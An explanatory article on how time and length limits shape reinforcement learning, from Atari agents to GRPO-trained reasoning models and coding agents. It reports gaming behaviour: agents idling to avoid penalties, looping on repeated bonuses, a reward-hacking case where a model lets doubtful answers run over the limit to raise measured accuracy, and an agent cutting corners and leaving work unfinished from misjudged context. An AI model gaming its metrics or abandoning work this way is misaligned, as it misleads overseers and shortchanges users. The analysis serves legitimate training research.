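Researchers still haven't settled on one limit. *ANO* (2026) records scores only when all lives are gone, but caps Atlantis at 27,000 steps because a game played well never ends. *Divergence-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) notes a limit of 100,000 steps, or almost two hours of play, for games such as Atlantis. If the score grows steadily, the longer limit alone would multiply the score by 3.7.

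*AtariBench* (2026), which tests models that take images and text as input, instead scores exactly 30 seconds of play. If a game ends early, it restarts immediately. *AtariBench* stopped scoring at game over because those scores depended strongly on whether the prompt led the model to play cautiously or boldly. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the standard deviation fell from 36.3 to 13.7 points on DemonAttack and from 106.6 to 86.6 on Phoenix, though the fixed-time figures come from only 10 runs per game. Restarting also greatly reduces the penalty for dying, so the protocol is a poor measure of a model's ability to stay alive.

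### Refusing to serve

Some agents learn to do nothing. In Pitfall and Tennis, random play earns far more negative than positive reward, so an agent that hasn't yet learned to play does better by staying idle. In Tennis, it can do this by never serving.

Rainbow-IQN's final Tennis score was −0.03, which is consistent with an agent that never serves. A random player scores −23.92, and the beginner whose results are the usual human baseline scores −8.3. On the common scale where random play is 0% and this baseline is 100%, an agent that never serves would score about 153%, which looks superhuman.

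The designers of the Arcade Learning Environment introduced the cap partly so that such games would always end. Toromanoff and colleagues reply that agents learn to do nothing even with the cap. This makes sense because an idle agent earns 0 whether the episode lasts five minutes or five hours, and it will prefer idling to any way of playing that it expects to end in a loss.

Other agents repeat the same rewarded action instead of progressing through the game. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent learned to collect the same one until time ran out. Toromanoff and colleagues saw similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. They suspect that reward clipping makes the problem worse in Kangaroo. Many Atari agents train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so reaching a new level earns no more than picking up another small bonus.

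### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy for stalling is a penalty on every step. In the waiting example, reducing the reward for waiting from 0.1 to below 0.05 makes the agent finish immediately, with or without a deadline. Raising the finishing reward above 10 has the same effect, but the reward needed grows with the discount factor and would have to exceed 100 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

A step penalty can lead the agent to quit if it can end the episode without finishing the task. Suppose the task takes 20 steps, with a reward of 5 on the last step and a penalty of $p$ on every step, and the agent can end the episode on the first step by crashing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, finishing is worth $4.13 - 18.2p$ and crashing is worth $-p$, so crashing is better when $p$ is above about 0.24. For an untrained agent that needs 100 steps to finish, crashing is better when $p$ is above about 0.03.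 A penalty that suits the trained policy can therefore stop the agent from ever learning it. The designer can remove the incentive to crash by adding a crash penalty larger than what the agent would gain by quitting.

Toromanoff and colleagues instead stop the episode after five minutes without any reward. They needed this rule because emulator bugs could freeze BattleZone and, less often, Yar's Revenge. Even 20 hours of random actions in a frozen game produced neither a reward nor an end to the episode, so one freeze could fill the agent's training data with useless steps.

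The rule saves computing time, but it doesn't make an idle Tennis player serve, since idling still earns 0. It also misses the loop in Bank Heist, where small rewards keep arriving. Detecting that loop would require the designer to define a measure of real progress for every game, such as new levels reached. In tasks with rare rewards, the allowed gap must be longer than the time a competent agent needs between rewards, or the rule will interrupt useful work.

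The learning rule should treat such a stop as a truncation, because an idle player could still have served and may have gone on to earn reward. If the game has frozen, every further step earns 0, and the critic can learn from the five frozen minutes that the state has a value of 0.

Plotting episode length next to the success rate helps to detect both biases. Episodes that always reach the limit without success suggest stalling. In GoToDoor, agents with the always-negative reward had shorter episodes than those with the mixed-sign reward but succeeded less often, because some opened the wrong door.

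## Handling responses and agent runs that hit a length limit

When developers train language models with reinforcement learning, they usually set the time limit in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. A model that reasons at length may reach the limit before it answers. The training program then has to score an unfinished text, often without a critic to estimate how it would have ended.

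### Scoring answers against a group

Here the language model is the policy, the question plus the text so far is the state, and each new token is an action. For a question with a checkable answer, such as a maths problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of, say, 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A response cut off at the length limit normally gets 0 because it contains no final answer to check.

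A critic for this task would have to predict from a half-finished piece of algebra whether the result will be right. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without one. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, and the program compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

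Every token of answer $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. The update makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the group has no effect on the update.

Without a critic, the program can't bootstrap from the last token of a cut-off answer. The designer can score the answer as a failure, mask it, or add a penalty that grows as an answer approaches the limit.

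### One group of eight answers

Suppose a model writes eight answers to one question. Three are correct, two are wrong and three reach the length limit. If the cut-off answers count as failures, the mean reward is 3/8 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so a correct answer gets a normalized reward of $(1-0.375)/0.484 = 1.29$ and every other answer gets $-0.77$.

The program can mask the cut-off answers in two ways. It can compute the mean and standard deviation from all eight rewards and then set the cut-off answers' advantages to zero. Or it can remove those answers first and compute the statistics from the remaining five rewards, which have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.490.

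| Treatment of the cut-off answers | Correct | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Masked after computing the statistics | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Removed before computing the statistics | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 |

Each treatment implies a guess about how the cut-off answers would have ended. Scoring them as failures assumes none would have been correct. Removing them first assumes they would have been correct as often as the finished ones. If a critic gave each cut-off answer a value of 0.6, the mean of all eight would also be 0.6, and the cut-off answers would again have an advantage of zero. The fraction that would have been correct will often be between 0 and 0.6.

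Masking after the statistics mixes the two assumptions. The cut-off answers still lower the mean, which makes the finished answers look better by comparison. The advantages of the five finished answers add up to $3 \times 1.29 - 2 \times 0.77 \approx 2.32$, so the update favours finishing overall, although it never directly discourages running over. If the program removes the cut-off answers first, the five advantages add up to zero and the update no longer favours finishing overall.

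The choice between scoring cut-off answers as failures and removing them matters most on hard questions. If one answer in a group of eight is correct and the other seven hit the length limit, scoring the seven as failures gives the correct answer an advantage of 2.65. Removing them leaves nothing to compare the correct answer with, so the model learns nothing from its only success. But if no answer in the group is correct, the model learns nothing even when cut-offs are scored as failures, because wrong and unfinished answers both earn 0.

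### DAPO's mask and graded penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, popularised masking under the name *overlong filtering*. The paper argues that a penalty for exceeding the length limit can fall on sound reasoning, which gives the model a misleading signal about whether that reasoning was valid.

The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a US school mathematics competition. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Adding the mask raised the score to 36% and made training more stable. After another change had brought it to 38%, a graded length penalty raised it to 41%. For an answer of $\ell$ tokens, the penalty is

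$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \ell \le L - B \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L-B)-\ell}{B} & L - B < \ell \le L \\[4pt] -1 & \ell > L \end{cases}$$

$L$ is the hard limit of 20,480 tokens and $B$ is a buffer of 4,096 tokens before it, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. The program adds the penalty to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the buffer, earns 0.5, and one that finishes exactly at the limit earns 0. A wrong answer earns at most −1, so even the longest correct answer earns more than any wrong one.

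The penalty gives the model a gradual signal. Under a hard limit, an answer that just fits earns full reward, while one that is a token longer earns none. With the buffer, a model that writes correct answers of 19,000 tokens can earn more reward by shortening them. If the mask stays on, the penalty can affect only answers that finish inside the buffer, because the mask removes those that run past it.

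These gains come from adding one change after another in a fixed order, so they don't show what each change would contribute alone. The AIME has 30 questions, so a gain of 3 points means solving about one more question on average.

*DAPO* also gives long answers more weight by weighting every token equally. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer first, which gives every answer the same weight. If the five finished answers in the example average 4,000 tokens and the limit is 8,000, the three cut-off answers contain 55% of the group's tokens. With equal weight per token, how those three answers are handled affects more than half of the training signal.

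### Forty per cent of answers over the limit

The graded penalty relies on most answers fitting within the limit. But in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and about 40% of its answers ran over at the start.

They scored these answers as failures. For any one question, the model's success rate is then a product:

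$$\text{success rate} = P(\text{finish in time}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{finished})$$

In the group of eight, overall accuracy is the share of answers that finished times the accuracy among those answers, or $5/8 \times 3/5 = 3/8$. Training can raise either factor. During the first 100 training steps, the share of cut-off answers fell sharply and overall accuracy rose, even though accuracy among the finished answers dropped. Accuracy among the finished answers improved only later.

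A drop of this kind doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasons worse. Suppose 60 of 100 answers finish and 70% of those are correct, giving 42 correct answers. If 90 finish later and 55% of those are correct, the total rises to about 50. The additional finished answers may come from harder questions whose answers used to hit the limit.

He and colleagues then compared the three treatments in the table, using groups of 16 answers. When they removed cut-off answers before computing the statistics, accuracy among finished answers rose as intended, but overall training accuracy fell and the model exceeded the length limit more and more often. They call this a form of reward hacking, meaning the model improved the number it was trained on without getting better at the task. Masking cut-off answers after computing the statistics gave results between those of removing them beforehand and not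 masking.

All three models had the same accuracy on the 2024 AIME when they could write up to 32K tokens, enough for almost every answer to finish. Training with the penalty therefore hadn't made the model worse at long reasoning than training with the mask. He and colleagues suggest that the mask may have brought no gain because it left fewer answers to learn from as more ran over the limit.

Scoring cut-offs as failures made the model more concise. In the first stage of training, its average answer on the AIME, measured with a 32K limit, shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, while accuracy stayed similar. When the team raised the training limit in later stages, both length and accuracy increased again. The team used no mask for its released models.

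The short first stage also saved computing time. In a separate comparison, one run had a 16K limit throughout, while another started at 8K and switched to 16K at step 540. Both reached about 60% on the AIME, but the run that started at 8K needed roughly 100 fewer training hours over 1,000 steps.

### The same mask at longer limits

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained another 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in stages with limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens. At each stage, they trained the same starting model with and without the mask (overlong filtering).

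Filtering clearly helped at the 8K limit, which about 30% of answers initially exceeded. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, the model trained without it did slightly better. The table gives the final scores in per cent under two limits on output length during testing. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Test | Filtered, 32K | Unfiltered, 32K | Filtered, 64K | Unfiltered, 64K |
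|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

According to the team, the unfiltered model led because it learned to write more concisely and so finished more answers within 32K tokens. If that were the only reason, its lead should shrink when both models can write 64K tokens. It does shrink on both AIME tests and on LiveCodeBench v5, but on LiveCodeBench v6 it stays at about 3 points. The AIME differences are also small. Random sampling alone gives an AIME 2024 score a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a lead of 1.2 could be chance. It is safer to conclude that filtering stopped helping as the limit grew.

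Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), an Alibaba-led team, found a similar pattern in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* when they trained two versions of Qwen3-8B with different length limits. Filtering helped substantially at 8K but little at 20K. Many of the answers that ran over at 20K were repetitive or had no prospect of ending, whereas more of those at 8K were cut off during useful reasoning.

This fits the calculation for the group of eight. Scoring every cut-off answer as 0 is a large error under a short limit, where many would have been correct, but is close to the truth under a long limit, where most would have failed anyway. A designer can measure the share that would have been correct by letting a sample of cut-off answers continue past the limit and counting how many are correct.

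The results at 8K still conflict. The Skywork team saw no lasting benefit from masking there, while the teams at NVIDIA and Alibaba did. They used different models and questions, and NVIDIA's first stage used fairly easy questions, most of which a much larger model could answer in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. The Skywork results also show that it matters whether masking happens before or after computing the group's statistics, so two teams that both report "filtering" may have run different experiments.

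### When an agent runs out of turns

A language model can also act as an agent. It writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the model decides what to do next. A run can end because the agent submits its work, or because it reaches a maximum number of turns, fills the model's *context* (the text it can take in at once) or runs out of time.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* that group scoring works for these runs without any change to the formula. The program scores each run as a whole and trains only on the tokens the model wrote, not the software's replies. But the reward may arrive only after dozens of turns, and every run in the group has to execute its commands. When agents write programs that train other models, a single execution takes almost 200 seconds on ordinary tasks, so eight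 runs of 20 such steps would need almost nine hours for one training question. The team generated tasks with tiny datasets, which cut each execution to under 15 seconds and the total for the same group to under 40 minutes.

At these costs, some limit is unavoidable. But stopping an agent leaves more behind than cutting off an answer does. A coding agent that runs out of turns has usually changed some files already, and the program can test whether the changes work.

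### Two coding agents and opposite results

Two projects that trained coding agents to fix reported problems in real software came to opposite conclusions about masking. Both tested their agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such problems from open-source Python repositories.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), a joint project with the Agentica team, trained Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning alone on about 4,500 tasks. It masked every run that filled its context, reached the maximum number of steps or spent more than 20 minutes generating text. The project calls this *compact filtering*. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42% in 200 training steps.

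Together AI gives two reasons for the mask. First, an agent may stumble on a correct fix in its first ten steps, fail to notice, and then edit unrelated files until it runs out of steps. Rewarding that run would also reinforce the aimless editing, which Together AI says can build up until training collapses. Second, the mask is meant to discourage the agent from thinking too long at each step.

The evidence for the first reason is a comparison on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, in which the mask prevented or delayed the collapse. The evidence for the second reason is weaker. In one run with the mask, the agent wrote less per step and took more steps as training went on, but the report shows no matching run without the mask.

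In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a different 32-billion-parameter model on about 60,000 examples from stronger models, then continued with reinforcement learning. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of runs reached a limit. Many of these agents kept writing and revising tests without submitting. When the team checked the files the agents had left behind, they found that 24.3% of the stopped runs had already solved the problem.

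The team therefore had the program submit the agent's work at the limit. A stopped run earned half the normal reward if the fix passed all the tests and nothing otherwise. They masked a run only when the infrastructure failed, for example when the task's isolated environment didn't start.

The algorithm compares each run with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose that, in a group of four runs, one submits a correct fix, one submits a wrong fix, one stops with a working fix, and one stops without one.

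| Run | No reward for stopped runs | Half reward for working fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted, correct | +1.00 | +0.83 |
| Submitted, wrong | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| Stopped, fix works | −0.33 | +0.17 |
| Stopped, no working fix | −0.33 | −0.50 |

With half reward, the update reinforces the run that solved the problem but didn't submit, though much less than the run that did both. With this scheme, reinforcement learning raised the agent's score from 57.8% to 61.4%. When Song and colleagues used DeepSWE's masking instead, the reward declined steadily and training collapsed.

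### Testing SWE-Master's explanation

Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the starting model and the data. DeepSWE started from a model with no special training for the task and used comparatively simple problems, while SWE-Master started from a model that had already learned from long expert runs and used more varied problems.

Some of DeepSWE's failed experiments are consistent with this. Together AI tried reinforcement learning on four versions of its model that had first learned from another model's runs, and none improved after 100 iterations. It also saw little improvement on two other sets of problems, where the agent often failed every attempt. So DeepSWE's recipe depended on its starting point and its data. But these runs stagnated rather than collapsed, and nothing in the report links their failure to the mask.

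The comparison in *SWE-Master* doesn't isolate the effect of masking, because the reward changed too. The masked agents got no credit for unsubmitted work, while the unmasked agents got half credit. *SWE-Master* also reports that when stopped runs got a reward of zero but weren't masked, the reward declined and training eventually collapsed. In both failed setups, a run that had solved the problem but hadn't submitted the fix earned nothing. The missing credit may therefore have hurt training at least as much as the masking did.

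The two projects were also fixing different problems. Together AI wanted to stop rewarding fixes that the agent had found by accident, while Song and colleagues wanted to stop wasting fixes that the agent had found but was too hesitant to submit. Whether a working fix in a stopped run deserves credit depends on which case is more common. Running the tests doesn't distinguish the two, but reading a sample of the stopped runs would help.

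A cleaner experiment would submit the work automatically in every run, keep the reward the same and change only whether the stopped runs are included in the update. To test the explanation about starting models, the team would also have to repeat the comparison on a model without the expert examples. Until then, we know from these results that DeepSWE's mask can fail in another project, but we don't know why it failed.

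Half reward also has the drawback of longer runs. SWE-Master's model tended to submit earlier before reinforcement learning. Afterwards its runs averaged about 111 turns out of a maximum of 150, and the most common length was between 120 and 140. Some of the extra turns were useful, since the agent ran more tests and solved more problems, but its success rate levelled off beyond about 125 turns.

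### What a mask conceals

A model that is never penalized for running out of time has no reason to finish unless it is likely to be right. The group of eight shows how likely. Suppose the model can either give an answer that is correct with probability $p$ or keep writing until the limit, and treat the group's mean and standard deviation as fixed. If the program removes cut-off answers before computing the statistics, giving the answer has an expected advantage of

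$$0.82\,p - 1.22\,(1-p)$$

and running over has an advantage of 0. Answering is better only if $p$ is above 0.6. If the program masks after the statistics, the threshold is 0.375. If it scores cut-offs as failures, answering is better whenever $p$ is above 0, because a wrong answer costs no more than an unfinished one.

When the program removes cut-off answers first, the threshold equals the accuracy of the finished answers, 60% in the example, so it can also rise during training. If the model lets one of its two wrong answers run over the limit, three of the four finished answers are correct and the threshold becomes 75%. If it does the same with the other, every finished answer is correct. The model still solves three questions in eight, but now five answers run over instead of three. This would produce the higher accuracy among finished answers, lower overall accuracy and increase in answers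 over the limit that the Skywork team saw.

Updates make wrong answers less probable but don't penalize endless ones. Without any planning by the model, text that never reaches a conclusion can therefore gradually replace doubtful conclusions.

There is some evidence against this concern. Alibaba's Liu and colleagues trained a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Without the mask, a growing share of its overlong answers repeated themselves without ending. With the mask, this share fell and stayed low. They suggest that the mask helps the model learn when to stop, because training no longer treats an interrupted answer as a finished wrong one. But the share would also fall if more sensible answers ran over the limit, and only a count of all overlong answers would show which happened.

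DeepSWE's rising step count is ambiguous for the same reason. Together AI interprets it as a shift towards reasoning across many steps, but an agent that drifted towards its limit because there was no penalty for reaching it would produce a similar curve. The higher test score shows that the agent improved overall, but not that all the extra steps were useful.

A designer who uses a mask should therefore track the share of runs that each limit stops, the accuracy among finished runs, and the accuracy with every stopped run counted as a failure. If accuracy among finished runs rises while overall accuracy falls, the mask is hiding a growing number of unfinished runs. The designer should count stops caused by broken equipment separately, because they are not evidence about the model.

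The purpose of the limit still determines which score is right. If users will give the model only 8K tokens, an answer that needs 9K is a failure, and masking it would train the model as if it had more tokens than it will get. If users will allow 32K and the 8K limit only saves computing time, the answer may be good. The designer can mask it, raise the limit, or let a sample of such answers finish and score them.

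## Whether language agents know and use the time they have left

To plan around a time limit, a language agent has to be given the total budget, estimate how much of it has passed, and change what it does as the rest runs out. It can fail at any one of these steps. An agent told at the start that it has 300 seconds may not be able to tell, six messages later, that 250 of them have passed. Another may be told that 50 seconds are left and still make a counter-offer when it should settle. Most language agents have had neither the time left as an input nor training in how to use it, whereas the simulated robots had both.

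### Tokens, turns and seconds

Software can limit a run by turns, tokens or seconds. Turns are the easiest for a model to count, because each one is visible in the conversation. The model normally gets no running count of tokens, so it has to estimate the length of what it has read and written. Elapsed time doesn't appear in the conversation unless the software adds timestamps or a tool reports how long it ran.

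Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the duration of a run with $N$ steps as

$$t_{\text{all}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( t_{\text{gen}}^{(i)} + t_{\text{tool}}^{(i)} \right)$$

where $t_{\text{gen}}$ is the time the model spends writing and $t_{\text{tool}}$ the time it waits for a tool. Without tools, time and tokens rise together. At 50 tokens per second, 2,000 tokens take 40 seconds. If the model then starts a program that runs for 200 seconds, the same text belongs to a four-minute run, and a token count would miss five sixths of it.

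The delay also changes which model does best. Ma and colleagues had models of different sizes play text adventure games and varied the delay after each action. With no delay and time budgets of 50 to 120 seconds, an 8-billion-parameter model beat models of 14 and 32 billion on the game Detective because it was faster and could take more steps. With a delay of about 50 seconds, all the models took a similar number of steps, and the largest did best.

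### Negotiating against a deadline

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer, one as the hiring manager and one as the candidate. They bargained over issues such as salary and start date, and each had a private table of what every option was worth. An agent could accept the latest offer, make a new one or walk away. Each negotiation had a time limit of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Every word in a message used up 0.4 seconds, roughly the pace of speech, on top of the time the model took to write the message.

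All the agents learned the total time at the start, and half of the pairs also saw the seconds left at every turn. With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, 12 of 300 pairs closed a deal without the countdown and 97 of 300 with it. The offers were worth about the same in both groups, and the conversations were about equally long. But the agents with the countdown had 6.4 times the odds of accepting an offer of the same value under the same deadline.

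The same model closed 98 to 100% of deals when it had a limit of five to nine messages instead of a time limit. The timed pairs without a countdown exchanged 6.7 messages on average, which was generally enough for a deal, but they didn't treat any of their turns as the last. The two set-ups aren't perfectly matched, though, because longer messages use up more of a time limit but not more of a turn limit.

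The agents may have needed more than a countdown. In another version, Sehgal and colleagues replaced it with a fixed line at every turn telling the agent that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency. Pairs given this warning closed more deals than pairs given the countdown, so at least part of the difficulty lay in turning the time left into a decision to settle. However, the warning is the same with 350 seconds left as with 10, so it can't help an agent hold out early and settle late.

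Two further tests were attempts to get the effect without an external clock. In one, the agents were reminded of the total budget at every turn, and in the other, they were told to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each action. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal, out of 300 per cell. Each test has its own baselines because the results drifted between batches.

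| Model | Extra instruction | Total given once | With the extra instruction | Time left shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Total repeated | 40.0 | 47.3 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Total repeated | 2.3 | 6.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Total repeated | 19.0 | 16.3 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Estimate the time | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Estimate the time | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | Estimate the time | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

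Repeating the total did little. Asking for an estimate worked better than the real countdown for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which suggests that this model could keep rough track of time but didn't do so unprompted. For GPT-5-mini, the same instruction either didn't help or made results worse. When the team stopped deducting 0.4 seconds per word, GPT-5-mini closed 95 to 98% of deals without the instruction and only 21 to 60% with it. Estimating takes time, and a wrong estimate may do more harm than none, but the experiment doesn't show which caused the drop.

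The countdown made a statistically significant difference in only 5 of 10 model configurations, so the jump from 4% to 32% does not represent all of them. Several of the others closed almost no deals with or without the countdown, so we can't learn much from the test about their sense of time. GPT-5 wrote about 1,800 tokens of reasoning per message and got through only two or three messages. In a second, harder negotiation, the countdown raised the closure rate from 0% to only 3–5%, even at the longer deadlines. The study also has no human negotiators for comparison, and its models date from 2025.

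Agents that are told the time also make little use of it when deciding whether to repeat a lookup. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents look something up again when enough time has passed for the answer to have changed. It scored their choices against those of human annotators, with guessing scoring 50%. The agents scored close to 50% without timestamps, and no model reached 65% even with a timestamp on every message. Changing the prompt helped most models little, but further training on such cases was more promising.

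### Does a cap teach budgeting?

The Skywork team found that training a model with cut-off answers scored as failures makes it write less. To budget its tokens, a model would also have to write less when the budget is small and more when it is large. To test for this, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Process*, trained three copies of the reasoning model Qwen3-8B with GRPO on hard mathematics problems, pairing each problem with a budget of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens and an instruction about urgency.

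One copy earned a reward only if its answer was correct and within the stated budget. The other two earned it for any correct answer, with caps of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. In the final test, every model could write up to 32,768 tokens, so only a model's own tendencies kept its answers short.

| Training | Correct and within 1,000 tokens | Correct and within 8,000 tokens | Average length, 1,000-token budget | Average length, 8,000-token budget |
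|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 22.8% | 7,554 | 8,977 |
| Correctness only, 16,000 cap | 3.7% | 66.9% | 5,120 | 5,599 |
| Correctness only, 8,000 cap | 28.4% | 79.5% | 1,892 | 2,413 |
| Reward depends on the budget | 73.3% | 78.4% | 421 | 1,409 |

The tighter cap more than halved the length of the answers, regardless of the budget. With eight times the budget, the model trained under the 8,000-token cap wrote only 1.3 times as much, about the same ratio as the untrained model. The model with the budget-dependent reward wrote 3.3 times as much, so only the reward taught the model to fit its answers to the budget. The reward lowered accuracy slightly. Under the 1,000-token budget, counting answers of any length, accuracy was 76.5% with the reward and 78.6% with the same cap but no such reward.

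In a toy experiment from the same paper, an agent chose one of five ways to deliberate before acting, and the slower ones were more accurate. When thinking took no time during training, the agent chose the slowest in 94% of episodes. Once thinking did take time, it missed the deadline in 79% of episodes, while an agent trained with the real thinking times never missed it.

Ma and colleagues trained for seconds instead of tokens. Their model could call a timer that reported the elapsed time. It first imitated worked solutions by larger models and then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

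$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{late} \\ r_f & \text{on time, wrong} \\ r_f + r + \lambda \sin\!\left(\dfrac{\pi}{2}\cdot\dfrac{t}{T_{\max}}\right) & \text{on time, correct} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_f$ is a fixed reward for finishing on time in the right format, $r$ is the reward for accuracy, and the last term grows with the share of the budget $T_{\max}$ that the model used. In the test, budgets were 75% of the time needed without a limit. The table gives the percentage of questions finished in time on the AIME, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and MATH (competition problems).

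| Training | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B) | 30.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| Imitation | 46.7 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| Imitation, then RL that ignores time | 33.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| Imitation, then RL with the time-based reward | 53.3 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Reinforcement learning that ignored time undid most of the gain from imitation on the AIME and all of it on MATH. The time-based reward preserved the gain, but its advantage over imitation alone was only two questions out of 30 on the AIME and none on MATH. Compared with the original Qwen3-8B, the fully trained model finished seven more AIME questions on time but got only two more right.

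I am wary of the bonus for using up the budget. A correct answer gets 31% of the bonus after a fifth of the time and all of it at the deadline, so a model that already has the answer can gain by waiting, like the stalling agents described earlier. In one published example, the model still answered after 1.36 of its 5.31 seconds. The reward in *Engagement Process* does not include this bonus, and its model left most of the 8,000-token budget unused.

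### Working for as long as the user asks

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, gave current coding agents 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks and told them to work for the whole of a specified period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent did every task three times from scratch, usually with each requested period four times as long as the previous one. The benchmarks' own time limits were disabled. The agents could look up the time, so missing information can't fully explain a poor result.

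They also asked each agent to predict how long a task would take it and, on 23 tasks, to estimate how long a finished run had taken. "Typical miss" below is the factor by which the agent's estimate was too high or too low, so 1 is perfect.

| Agent | Ended within 5% of the request | Typical miss, requested time | Typical miss, forecast | Typical miss, looking back without time cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
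| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 | 2.9 | about 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 | 2.6 | about 2.6 |

Fable made the best forecasts but was worst at keeping to a requested time, so the two abilities are separate. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times as long, Fable worked 1.9 times as long, Sol 5 times and Astra 12 times. Fable mostly stopped when it considered the task done. On open-ended work, where there is always more to improve, it responded more strongly, by a factor of roughly 8. The gap between Fable and Astra remained when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran each model in the other's software.

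The last column shows that the agents had been reading the time from their logs. When Sol could see its full transcript, its estimate of how long a finished run had taken was typically off by 7%. After the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues, it was off by a factor of more than five. Most of that error came from short science questions. Excluding those, all three agents were off by a factor of 2 or less.

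An agent can end on time without using the time. Of 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, there were 14 in which the agent slept after apparently finishing and 74 in which it went back over earlier work. Astra's longest runs were about 12 times as long as its shortest, but scored higher on only 23% of tasks. If a question takes 20 seconds, waiting out the remaining minute follows the instruction but has no benefit. *AgentTime* therefore measures how closely agents keep to a requested duration, not how well they use a maximum time, where stopping early is often right. It also uses only one run per task and request, and a single wording of the instruction.

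### Hurrying towards a limit that isn't there

An agent that responds to its budget can still go wrong if it misjudges how much is left. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes this in Devin, the company's coding agent. When Sonnet 4.5 thought its context was nearly full, it summarised its progress and hurried to finish the task. It sometimes took shortcuts or left work unfinished even though it had plenty of context left. It consistently underestimated its remaining tokens, while giving very precise figures for them. Cognition called this "context anxiety". Cutting corners can be sensible near a real limit, so the error here was in the model's estimate of its remaining tokens.

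Reminders at the start of the prompt weren't enough, so Cognition repeated them at the end. It got good results by enabling a context window of a million tokens but never using more than 200,000. The model then behaved as if it had ample room.

Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, suggests why that trick could work. Sonnet 4.5 receives the size of its window at the start and a count of the remaining tokens after each tool call. A larger window would have increased both numbers. If Devin's runs received these updates, though, it is odd that the model's estimates were too low, since the right figure was in its input. Cognition reports no failure rates or controlled comparison, so this is one company's observation of a model that Anthropic has since deprecated.

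Anthropic saw the same behaviour. In a later engineering post, it reports that summarising the earlier conversation wasn't enough to keep Sonnet 4.5 on task, so its developers had to clear the context and hand over to a fresh agent with notes. Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says it was gone, which made the resets unnecessary.

Opus 4.5 may have stopped hurrying because it is a better model, or because it had no countdown to react to, since it isn't on the documentation's list of models that receive one. Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 do receive a countdown and would make a fairer test. Many newer models don't, including Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1, and Opus 4.7 and its successors. For these, a developer can set a token budget for a whole run, and the model sees it count down. Anthropic's *Task budgets* calls this budget advisory, so the software's actual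 cutoff may differ from the number the model sees.

### Showing, varying and testing the clock

Designers should first of all show the agent the budget that the software will enforce, in the same unit, and update it every turn. A token countdown is a poor guide to a limit in seconds if the agent waits for tools. If there is a hard stop as well as an advisory budget, the two should agree and leave the agent enough room to submit its work.

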